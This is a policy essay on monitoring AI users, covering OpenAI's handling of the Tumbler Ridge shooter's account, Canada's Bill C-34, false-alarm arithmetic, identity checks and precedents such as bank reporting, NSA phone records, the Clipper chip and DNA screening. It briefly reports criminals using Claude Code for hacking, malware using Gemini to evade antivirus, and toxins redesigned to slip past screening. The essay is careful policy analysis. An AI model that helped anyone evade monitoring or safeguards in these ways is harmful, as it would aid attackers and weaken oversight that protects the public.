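Companies use the flags and reviewers to find individuals. Those they have publicly reported catching are mostly criminals and state-backed groups who used the models heavily. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had built a hacking system around the same tool and aimed it at about 30 targets. That month Google reported on experimental malware that used the company's Gemini model to rewrite its own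 code to evade antivirus programs.

OpenAI's February 2026 report covers more ordinary crime. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports that one group of accounts wrote advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of them a month. Other users posed as law firms and targeted people who had already lost money to fraud.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes one user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff and used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. Monitoring gave OpenAI a rare look at the operation but apparently didn't stop it.

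These reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some serious offenders. They can't show what share it catches, since the companies choose the cases and don't know how many they missed. Some of the misses have come up at a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, an aggregator's summary of the evidence, mentions a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers had used AI. It also cites a report by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, which found that ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80 per cent. If those figures are right, OpenAI could prevent some harm by refusing more often, without watching anyone more closely.

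### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police figures in Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. Six of the dead were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had known about the shooter's ChatGPT account for eight months.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, and a human reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The shooter also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

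Victims and their families dispute part of this in lawsuits, alleging that OpenAI's safety team recommended going to the police and that company leaders overruled it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They allege that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, made the decision. OpenAI's strategy chief replied that Lehane had no part in it, which does not rule out that someone else overruled the team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for the failure to report the account.

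Outsiders can't judge the decision because they haven't seen the chats. British Columbia has asked for them, and its attorney general says OpenAI refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province sued the company in California in September. It is also unknown whether the police would have prevented the attack.

Still, the case is weak evidence for collecting more information, because the software found the account and people at OpenAI discussed it. What failed afterwards was the rule for calling the police and the effort to keep a banned user out. OpenAI has since loosened the rule, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time to be referred, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave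 no breakdown of the referrals. OpenAI has about a billion users, so 200 referrals is one for every five million people. It would be much more useful to know how many of the 200 were dangerous.

Keeping banned users out is harder without more surveillance. The surest method would be to make everyone prove their identity before opening an account, which would burden a billion people to enforce bans on a tiny number of them.

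### Canada's legal response

Canadian privacy law allows a company to tell the authorities about a risk of significant harm, but doesn't require it to. After the shooting, several politicians wanted to change that. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued against the change in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He thinks a duty to report would push companies to monitor more, and a low threshold for reporting would send police after people who had done nothing. He would rather make companies explain their rules and judge them on whether they follow those rules.

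He also compared chatbots with email, telling BetaKit in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their messages and report on them. The comparison isn't perfect, because Google carries an email from one person to another, whereas OpenAI's model writes half of the conversation and may be helping with the plan. That gives OpenAI more responsibility for its model's replies, but it doesn't follow that the company should pass on users' messages.

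The government's Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, is fairly close to Geist's position. Under the first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada, when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would have to give a new regulator its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of times it had notified them. The chatbot provisions do not require the company to report users. The regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

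According to the same summary, services wouldn't have to monitor proactively for all harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt people who announce a murder unless something checks every conversation. The check doesn't have to create a record, since the model could stop and give a telephone number without storing anything extra. The bill would be better if it stated that no such record is required.

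Critics of Bill C-34 fear that companies will go further than it requires. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that a "crisis intervention service" could include the police. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told MPs that platforms trying to avoid fines could suppress lawful speech, according to CityNews' *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'* (2026). The fines are large enough to have that effect, with an ordinary maximum of C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (DLA Piper, 2026).

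The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 19 November, and the regulator would take about 18 months to set up, so the system probably couldn't begin before mid-2028. British Columbia's attorney general has asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

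### Why rare dangers produce false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 1,200 of them, one in a million, are planning mass harm. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Now suppose the company instead checks only the 100,000 people who have applied to use a restricted capability, such as advanced help with hacking, and 100 of them are dangerous. These numbers are invented, and the classifier is probably better than any real one.

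| | Every user | Applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1.2 billion | 100,000 |
| Dangerous people among them | 1,200 | 100 |
| True alarms | 1,188 | 99 |
| False alarms | About 1.2 million | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. The results differ because dangerous people are assumed to be a thousand times more common among the applicants. If they were no more common there than elsewhere, the 100,000 applicants would include an average of 0.1 dangerous people, and almost every alarm would be false. Checking a small group makes alarms more reliable only if the capability attracts dangerous people.

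Human reviewers can sort the alarms, but at five minutes each, the 1.2 million false ones would take 100,000 hours, or about 55 people working for a year. A large company could afford that, though a stranger would read an innocent person's conversation for each false alarm. If the reviewers dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the true ones, they would refer about 12,000 innocent people and 1,069 dangerous ones to the police. For most referrals to be correct, they would have to dismiss slightly more than 99.9 per cent of the false alarms, and reviewers that strict would probably dismiss more of the dangerous people too. OpenAI's original rule on imminent planning was strict in this way, and under it the company did not refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police.

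The error rate also depends on what the classifier checks. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of conversations rather than people, and each person has 100 conversations a year, about 9.5 per cent of innocent users, or 114 million people, would get at least one flag (1 − 0.999^100, assuming independent errors). A company that advertises a low error rate should say whether the rate is per message, conversation or user.

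The narrow scheme has the opposite weakness. If the 100 dangerous applicants are among the original 1,200, the other 1,100 never apply and nobody checks them. How much that matters depends on what those 1,100 can do without the restricted capability.

### Checking identity before granting access

Some developers already run schemes like the one in the second column. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before using certain models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it added Trusted Access for Cyber, which refuses fewer questions about cyberattacks from security specialists who prove who they are. Since May 2025 Anthropic has blocked answers that could help someone make a biological weapon, with exemptions for vetted organisations that have a legitimate need.

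This is targeted regulation by a private company. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech doesn't have to show a passport. The company checks only applicants who have asked for something dangerous, and they know about the check beforehand, which is fairer than finding out afterwards that somebody has read their chats.

Applicants lose their anonymity, and some have good reasons to want it. A researcher who studies a repressive government's spyware may not want a company to hold a copy of her passport together with a log of her questions. If hackers stole those records, they would learn who knows how to break into computers and what each person had been working on.

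Vetting also turns away honest people. If it wrongly refused 5 per cent of the 99,900 harmless applicants in the example, about 5,000 researchers would lose access, or 50 for each dangerous person it could stop. Some researchers would be refused more often than others. A university laboratory can supply a letterhead and a compliance officer, but a self-taught researcher in Lagos may have neither, and OpenAI accepts documents only from certain countries. Attackers, meanwhile, need no approval to look for flaws in the same software. A right to appeal, with a deadline and a written reason, would help, and so would an independent body that could vouch for people without an employer.

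Approved accounts are also worth stealing, so a company has to keep monitoring them after approving them. It can monitor them much more closely than would be tolerable for the general public, because the 100,000 people being monitored agreed to it.

Identity checks wouldn't have helped prevent the Tumbler Ridge shooting, since the shooter didn't need a restricted capability. To address cases like that, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and how the attackers got their weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even where the information is available elsewhere online. This requires no surveillance, but historians and journalists will get worse answers. The company also plans stricter limits for people whose recent chats contain warning signs, and for those its software predicts are under 18. Applying those limits does require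 analysing what people write.

### Scanning private messages

Monitoring what people write to a chatbot is technically easy because the company has to process the text to answer it. By contrast, services such as WhatsApp and Signal cannot search their users' private messages, because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read them.

Client-side scanning gets round this by checking the message on the phone before encryption. To find known illegal images, the phone calculates a short fingerprint of each picture and compares it with a list of fingerprints of those images. The fingerprint is designed to stay the same if someone crops or resizes the picture slightly. If enough pictures match, the phone alerts the company or the authorities. To find new images, or adults grooming children, the phone has to run a classifier, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

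In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to detect child abuse material, including in encrypted chats. The European Parliament's position, from November 2023, exempted end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states argued for another two years, and in November 2025 they agreed on a version that dropped compulsory detection but let companies continue scanning voluntarily. The Parliament and the member states then had to negotiate a common text, though neither side's position would force a service to scan encrypted messages.

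Security researchers have objected to the technique since well before that. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and a dozen other specialists argued that it puts a search tool on every phone and relies on a secret list to limit what the tool looks for. Users can't tell from a list of fingerprints whether it covers abuse images or pictures of a protest. A government that wants to search for something else only has to change the list. The tool also gives hackers something new to attack, while careful criminals can avoid detection by altering their files or using another app.

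In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would check iPhone photographs by matching their digital fingerprints. Within weeks, outsiders had made harmless pictures whose fingerprints matched those of unrelated ones. Apple's design required about 30 matches and a human check before it reported anyone, so such a picture wouldn't have led straight to an arrest. But the company dropped the plan in December 2022.

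Neither Plan A nor the European and American laws on AI developers would involve scanning private messages to control AI, and Canada's C-34 explicitly excludes private messaging. Such scanning would do little to prevent misuse, because people can misuse a model without messaging anyone.

A separate Canadian bill, the Lawful Access Act, would affect private communication by making electronic service providers keep more metadata (records such as who contacted whom and when) and making it easier for police to obtain. The House of Commons has passed it, and the Senate proposed amendments on 25 November, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). The bill doesn't require anyone to scan messages. The government denies that the bill calls for back doors, and describes a "safe bridge" over which companies would hand over data. Natalie Campbell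 of the Internet Society told AFP that criminals could use the bridge too, according to Gulf News' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access*.

### Models that no company can watch

Regulators have reason to pay more attention to how people use models because training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in Europe and elsewhere count only training compute, but a developer can train a smaller model and let it work longer on each question or try many times. In his illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that computes much more at inference.

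Repeated attempts can greatly improve a small model's chance of solving a problem. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^60), and a user who can recognise a correct answer can then pick it out. The method suits hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked, much better than biology, where each test of an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

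Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and found that 15 of them rest on technology that at least one major provider already sells or uses. The ratings are his own, though a second person re-rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. The methods work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Know-your-customer checks are also harder for inference than for large chip rentals. A provider can question the few customers who rent thousands of chips, but inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs.

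Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machine, where the provider has no account to ban and no conversations to review. The people behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister had local models available when ChatGPT refused to help.

For now, people who use unmonitored models usually give up some ability, because the best models run only on their developers' servers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that using more computing power when a model answers narrows the gap. They cite a technique that raised a model with about four billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, to the level of o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. If the gap closes, people who want to cause harm may use an unmonitored model instead of trying to trick a monitored one. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the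 Centre for the Governance of AI, want governments and companies to add oversight of cloud providers and AI agents, and to make society more resilient to the misuse that still occurs.

Cloud oversight would reach people who run a downloaded model on rented chips, but not people who run it on their own. To monitor a model on a home computer, a government would need software on that computer to check each prompt before the model answers. This would be client-side scanning applied to prompts instead of photographs, but the owner of an open-weight model could run it without the scanner.

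## What earlier monitoring schemes achieved and what they cost

No government has yet put a scanner on home computers to check what people ask an AI model, so any estimate of the effects is a guess. Earlier monitoring schemes are better evidence than intuition, though each differs from AI in important ways. American banks have reported on their customers since the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone records in bulk for years, and companies that make DNA to order check what people buy. Officials have also pressed manufacturers to build police access into encrypted phones.

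### Bank reports

The idea that compute providers should check their customers comes from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records of transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, describe what followed as "a largely one-way ratchet". Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986, during the war on drugs, and extended the duties of money-transfer firms in 1994. After the attacks of September 2001, it required more checks on customers and a search for terrorist funds.

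Congress has never raised the $10,000 limit, although $10,000 in 1970 was worth more than $80,000 in today's money. Inflation has therefore made ever smaller transactions reportable, much as cheaper hardware would push smaller users over a fixed compute threshold. But the low limit is useful. The IRS, the American tax authority, says the median cash report in its criminal investigations was for a little over $12,000, which a limit adjusted for inflation would have missed.

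Firms report suspicious activity and large cash transactions to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million large-cash reports that year. Officials searched the files about 64 million times, so they evidently find them worth consulting.

Most suspicious-activity reports still do not seem to help an investigation. FinCEN cites FBI figures for five kinds of case, including terrorism, drugs and complex financial crime. In these cases, about 20,000 reports, or one in 240, concerned people the FBI was investigating. The true share of useful reports is higher, because other agencies also use the files and a report may become useful years later, but nobody has published it.

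The reports do more to build cases than to start them. The main suspect appeared in at least one report in 88.6 per cent of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened in 2025, but only 11.7 per cent of their investigations began with a report. The higher figure doesn't show that the reports helped, since anyone who handles a lot of cash will appear in them.

Estimates of the money recovered are very low. Ronald Pol, who researches anti-money-laundering rules, calculated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that they affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his figures, which show authorities intercepting about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. Pol warns that the data are poor and the findings "cannot be definitive". Basel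 Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) gives a lower cost, $206 billion for financial institutions in 2023, but agrees that confiscation rates are very low.

Defenders can fairly object that money recovered leaves out the crimes that the rules deterred. If each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, the rules would have to prevent about $203 billion of criminal income a year, on top of the $3 billion recovered, to cover their $206 billion cost. That is roughly 6 per cent of what criminals would otherwise make, or 9 per cent using Pol's cost figure. Neither percentage is absurd, but there is no direct evidence for either. Judge and Kashyap consider the system an "obvious improvement" on having no rules, but suspect that it falls far short of what is possible.

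Money-laundering rules also harm some people who have done nothing wrong. A bank that fears a fine may find it cheaper to close an account than to investigate it. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Falling profits and fear of the laundering rules each explain part of the decline. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Judge and Kashyap also cite research showing that prosecutors in the 1990s added laundering charges to minor drug cases, which lengthened sentences for low-level offenders.

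A similar scheme for AI would give compute providers almost the same incentives as banks. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, while the law protects a bank that reports an innocent customer. Compute providers would therefore report anything odd and turn away foreign start-ups with complicated ownership.

A reporting scheme for AI training would produce far fewer reports than financial monitoring does, at least with a high threshold. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, which receives some 59,000 cash reports a day. Training runs above 10^26 FLOP are rare enough that an official could read every report and call the customer.

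Banking also has a targeted scheme that compute regulators could copy. Investigators send FinCEN the name of someone they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and banks check whether they have dealt with that person. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 such requests covering 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 matches, about nine per subject. The scheme exposes fewer people than the mass reports do, but nobody can prove that it works better, because FinCEN doesn't say how many convictions followed.

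The Treasury now seems to agree that the balance is wrong. In 2026 FinCEN proposed letting banks devote more attention to high-risk customers and less to the rest, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had measured success "by the volume of paperwork".

### The telephone records programme

From 2006, a secret American court ordered certain telephone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

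An analyst could search the archive only from a "seed", a phone number that the NSA had reasonable grounds to associate with a terrorist organisation. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. But a search could go three steps out, to the seed's contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If everyone calls 75 people and no contacts overlap, one seed leads to 75 + 75² + 75³ numbers, or about 428,000.

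Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency inside the executive branch, reported on it the following January. The board had access to secret files and closely examined a dozen cases that the intelligence agencies considered successes. It found "no instance in which the program directly contributed to the discovery" of a previously unknown plot, according to an excerpt of the report reproduced by Free Government Information. The board thought the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect in seven years. He had sent money to a Somali militant group but wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

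The agencies had earlier said that their surveillance programmes, taken together, had helped in 54 cases. They also objected to counting only foiled plots, arguing that when investigators search and find no American contacts, they can infer that a foreign plot probably doesn't extend to the United States and put their people elsewhere. Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, largely accepted this argument and voted against ending the programme.

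A negative answer has value, as the agencies say, but that is a weak argument for bulk collection because the telephone companies already kept these records for billing. A review group that President Obama appointed concluded that investigators could have obtained the useful information in time with ordinary court orders.

The same board reported in July 2014 on Section 702, the law behind PRISM, which lets the NSA obtain the messages of chosen foreigners abroad from American internet companies. The board found the programme valuable and credited it with contributing to well over a hundred arrests. The programme was broad by most people's standards, covering about 89,000 targets in 2013 along with anyone who wrote to them, but an analyst had to choose each target for a reason. The same agency, facing roughly the same enemy and judged by the same reviewers, got much better results when it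 started from suspects than when it started from everybody.

The telephone programme continued for nearly two years after the verdict. Common Dreams (2015) reported that the recommendation to end it was still "Not implemented" a year later. Congress then replaced it with a system under which the companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two steps of a suspect. The board, known as PCLOB, also reviewed the replacement. The NSA had spent about $100 million on it and got unique information from it twice. In 2018 the NSA received 434 million records, many of them duplicates, for only 11 targets. It deleted three years of records because they included some it had no right to receive, then stopped using the system in early 2019.

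An AI regulator could leave billing records with cloud companies and request particular ones when it suspects a hidden training run. It would lose little if the companies kept the records long enough. The comparison is weaker for chips that a developer owns and hides, because there may be no provider to ask and no suspect to start from. The 434 million records also show that a "targeted" rule can start with 11 suspects and still collect data on millions of people.

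### Reading and searching after Snowden

People who know that someone may be watching might avoid lawful subjects, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records what people decide not to read. Snowden's leaks gave researchers an unusual opportunity to measure it, since much of the world learned about the surveillance in the same week.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", which he took from a list of terrorism keywords used by the Department of Homeland Security. The articles had over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid the subjects if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average rating was 2.62 on a scale of 1 to 5, close to the middle.

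Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent after June 2013. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them at the time of the leaks. He found a sudden drop equal to about a third of the views in May. Two wars in Gaza had greatly increased views of the article on Hamas, so he repeated the analysis without it, and the drop shrank to 24 per cent. The trend also reversed, from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of 26,000.

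Total views of English Wikipedia fell by 15 per cent at the same time. Subtracting that decline gives a more cautious estimate than the headline figure: surveillance might explain a fall of about 9 percentage points, or some 260,000 views a month.

The evidence for a long-term decline is weaker. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's care but points out that the article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for the whole of Wikipedia covered every platform. Desktop views of almost any article could therefore have declined while total views rose, even if NSA surveillance had no effect on readers. But the move to phones can't easily explain a sudden drop in one month, and Penney found no similar fall in a comparison group of less sensitive security articles.

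In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) studied Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners during 2013. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble. Searches for terms that might bring trouble with the American government fell by roughly 10 per cent after the Snowden leaks, though Penney cites 5 per cent from the same research. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally embarrassing terms. Google publishes search volume only as an index from 0 to 100, so the researchers couldn't calculate how many searches had been lost.

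StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistics blog post about an early version of the study, called the effect "small but definite" and said it was a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. That seems right, as most people evidently carried on as before. In a survey quoted in a press article that Strategic Study India (2016) reposted, 13 per cent said they had avoided certain terms online.

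The effect may also wear off. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the dip in Google searches lasted only a few months. Students who extended the Wikipedia series to 2019 found that the old upward trend had returned, and they saw no clear effect in five other languages. They had to combine data from two counters, so their result is no more reliable than Penney's.

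Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found that Americans soon lost interest in protecting their privacy. Use of Tor, which hides a person's location and browsing, rose by at most 10 per cent, and only between the third and fifth weeks after the first leak. The birth of Prince George drew far more searches than PRISM did. These figures measure interest in privacy rather than self-censorship, so they don't capture people who stopped searching for terms like "dirty bomb" but installed no privacy tools.

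None of these researchers studied chatbots. The chilling effect could be larger with chatbots, because people tell them more than they type into a search box and company staff may read it. It could also be smaller, if users don't read the terms and conditions. OpenAI already has the data to check whether people asked less about violence or suicide after it announced that it sometimes calls the police. The answer matters because someone who stops asking about suicidal thoughts loses more than someone who skips an encyclopaedia article.

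### Access built for the state

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which was designed to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen.

1. The manufacturer gave every chip its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it.
2. When a call began, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation.
3. Each phone also transmitted a short block of data containing the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's own key, and the chip's serial number.
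4. Police with legal authority recorded the call, read the serial number and asked both agencies for their halves.
5. With the complete key they could recover the temporary one and decrypt the call.

Splitting the key was a sensible safeguard, since one corrupt official couldn't misuse it alone, but users could still evade monitoring. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a phone accepted the block of data if it passed a 16-bit check. Such a check has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, typically in under an hour. The call would then be encrypted as strongly as before, but the police couldn't read it.

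Customers didn't want the Clipper chip. Its encryption method was secret, foreign buyers had no reason to trust a phone whose keys the US government held, and free encryption software with no police access was already on the internet. Using the chip was voluntary, so people could ignore it, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

The government also restricted exports of strong encryption. For much of the 1990s, companies generally needed special permission to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student using about 250 computers found the correct one in three and a half hours. Foreign companies supplied encryption that American companies could not freely export. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.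 American firms complained that they were losing sales, online shops needed effective security, and the government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

The weak versions were still available after the rule ended because nobody had removed them. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites into using the old export-grade encryption. Rules that require a deliberate weakness should therefore include a plan for removing it.

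These export controls are a good precedent for AI models, which are as easy to copy as encryption software, but a poor one for chips.

The danger of access built for the police became clearer in 2024. A 1994 law, CALEA, requires American telephone companies to design their networks so that officials with a court order can tap a line. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group, had reached systems that the companies use for these taps. The White House later said the group had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had taken call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance requests. Knowing whom the FBI is tapping helps a foreign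 spy service see which of its agents the Americans have found.

The wiretap law put an especially valuable target inside a badly defended network, but the case doesn't prove that the law let the hackers in. They exploited ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched equipment, and a network without wiretap systems would still have had call records to steal. Unknown intruders had already used the wiretap functions in Vodafone's Greek exchanges to listen to more than a hundred people, including the prime minister, in 2004 and 2005.

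For AI, the closest parallels are Plan A's taps on inference and any central store of flagged conversations. A remote halt for chips carries a different risk, since someone who stole the keys could switch off data centres without reading anything. A signed reply that gives a chip's rough location is much safer than any of these, because an intruder who broke into the system would learn little beyond where some chips are.

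### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, which make it from a sequence the customer sends. Many companies check these orders so that nobody can simply buy the genes of a dangerous virus. They compare the sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any match. They also check that the customer exists and has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. If the explanation isn't good enough, they refuse the order and may tell the authorities.

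This checkpoint applies only to people who buy one unusual product, and it doesn't require an AI company to read anyone's chats. It also stops an order whether the buyer got advice from a monitored model, an open-weight one or a textbook.

The main problem with gene synthesis screening is coverage. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium says its members, who promise to screen, account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. A buyer whom one company refuses can try another, so the least careful supplier largely determines how much protection there is. In a test described in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The FBI knew about the test, and fragments aren't a working virus, but the result was far worse than the 80 per cent figure suggests, since that figure doesn't measure how well members screen.

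AI may make the checks easier to evade. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that protein-design software could rewrite known toxins so that screening programs often missed them. The team warned the companies before publishing and helped them update the programs, which then caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The tests were done only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned toxins would have been harmful. The quick repair is encouraging because it required no new information about customers.

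The rules have lagged behind. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required American suppliers to screen, though Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year to require it. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties in its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve.

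A compulsory rule with regular test orders would fix much of this with little loss of privacy. Regulators who want cloud companies to check large customers should also test those checks, by sending in fake customers and publishing how many got through. But DNA suppliers can compare an order with a list of known dangers, which AI companies mostly cannot do.

### The schemes compared

The benefits and costs in this table come from very different kinds of evidence, so they don't support an exact ranking.

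| | Bank reports | Telephone records, 2006–15 | PRISM (Section 702) | Clipper and built-in wiretaps | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is watched? | Almost everyone with a bank account | Customers of certain telephone companies | Chosen foreigners abroad, and anyone who writes to them | Potentially anyone who uses the phone or network | People who order custom DNA |
| What does the watcher collect? | Identity, large cash transactions, suspicious activity | Numbers, times and lengths of calls | Messages and other online data | The content of calls | The sequence, the buyer's identity, sometimes the purpose |
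| Does it go on always? | Yes | Yes | While someone is a target | The access is permanent, but tapping needs legal authority | At each order |
| Who holds the information? | Banks and the Treasury; police can search the reports | The NSA | Internet companies and intelligence agencies | Telephone companies and police; for Clipper, two agencies held the keys | Mostly the suppliers |
| Measured benefit | About $3 billion a year intercepted worldwide; 11.7% of IRS criminal investigations began with a report; deterrence unknown | No unknown plot discovered; arguably one suspect identified | Contributed to well over 100 arrests | Clipper: almost none, as few people bought it; wiretaps: no figure for what built-in access added | 2 of 38 suppliers didn't ship in one test; deterrence unknown |
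| Measured cost | $206 billion to over $300 billion a year worldwide; lost access to banking | Five years of call records on people under no suspicion | After the 2013 leaks, about 9 points fewer views of sensitive articles and 5–10% fewer sensitive searches, perhaps temporarily | Salt Typhoon copied information about court-ordered surveillance | Few public figures on delays or refusals of honest orders |

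## What courts and rights law allow

Bank reporting and the NSA's collection of telephone records both rested on the third-party doctrine, the American legal idea that people who give information to a company can't object when the company passes it to the government. If the doctrine applied fully to AI, officials could collect cloud firms' customer lists and chatbot companies' logs without asking a judge. The Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrine twice since 2018, but both cases concerned where people's phones had been, and an AI regulator would mostly want other information.

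### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search someone's home or papers. A judge grants one if there is probable cause, roughly a fair chance of finding evidence of a crime. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for the records their bank keeps about them. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same about the phone numbers a person dials.

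*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first big exception. The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's phone company without a warrant. The Court held 5–4 that the FBI needed one, because such records reveal nearly everywhere a person goes and few people can manage without a phone.

The second exception came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They got a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to report which phones had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. According to National Law Review's *Your Location Data Is Now Your Own* (2026), Google sent anonymous data on 19 accounts, and the police picked nine and asked for two hours of their movements. The police then asked for the names behind three, including Okello Chatrie's.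 They didn't go back to a judge for either request.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie may not benefit from the ruling. The trial judge had already found the warrant unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

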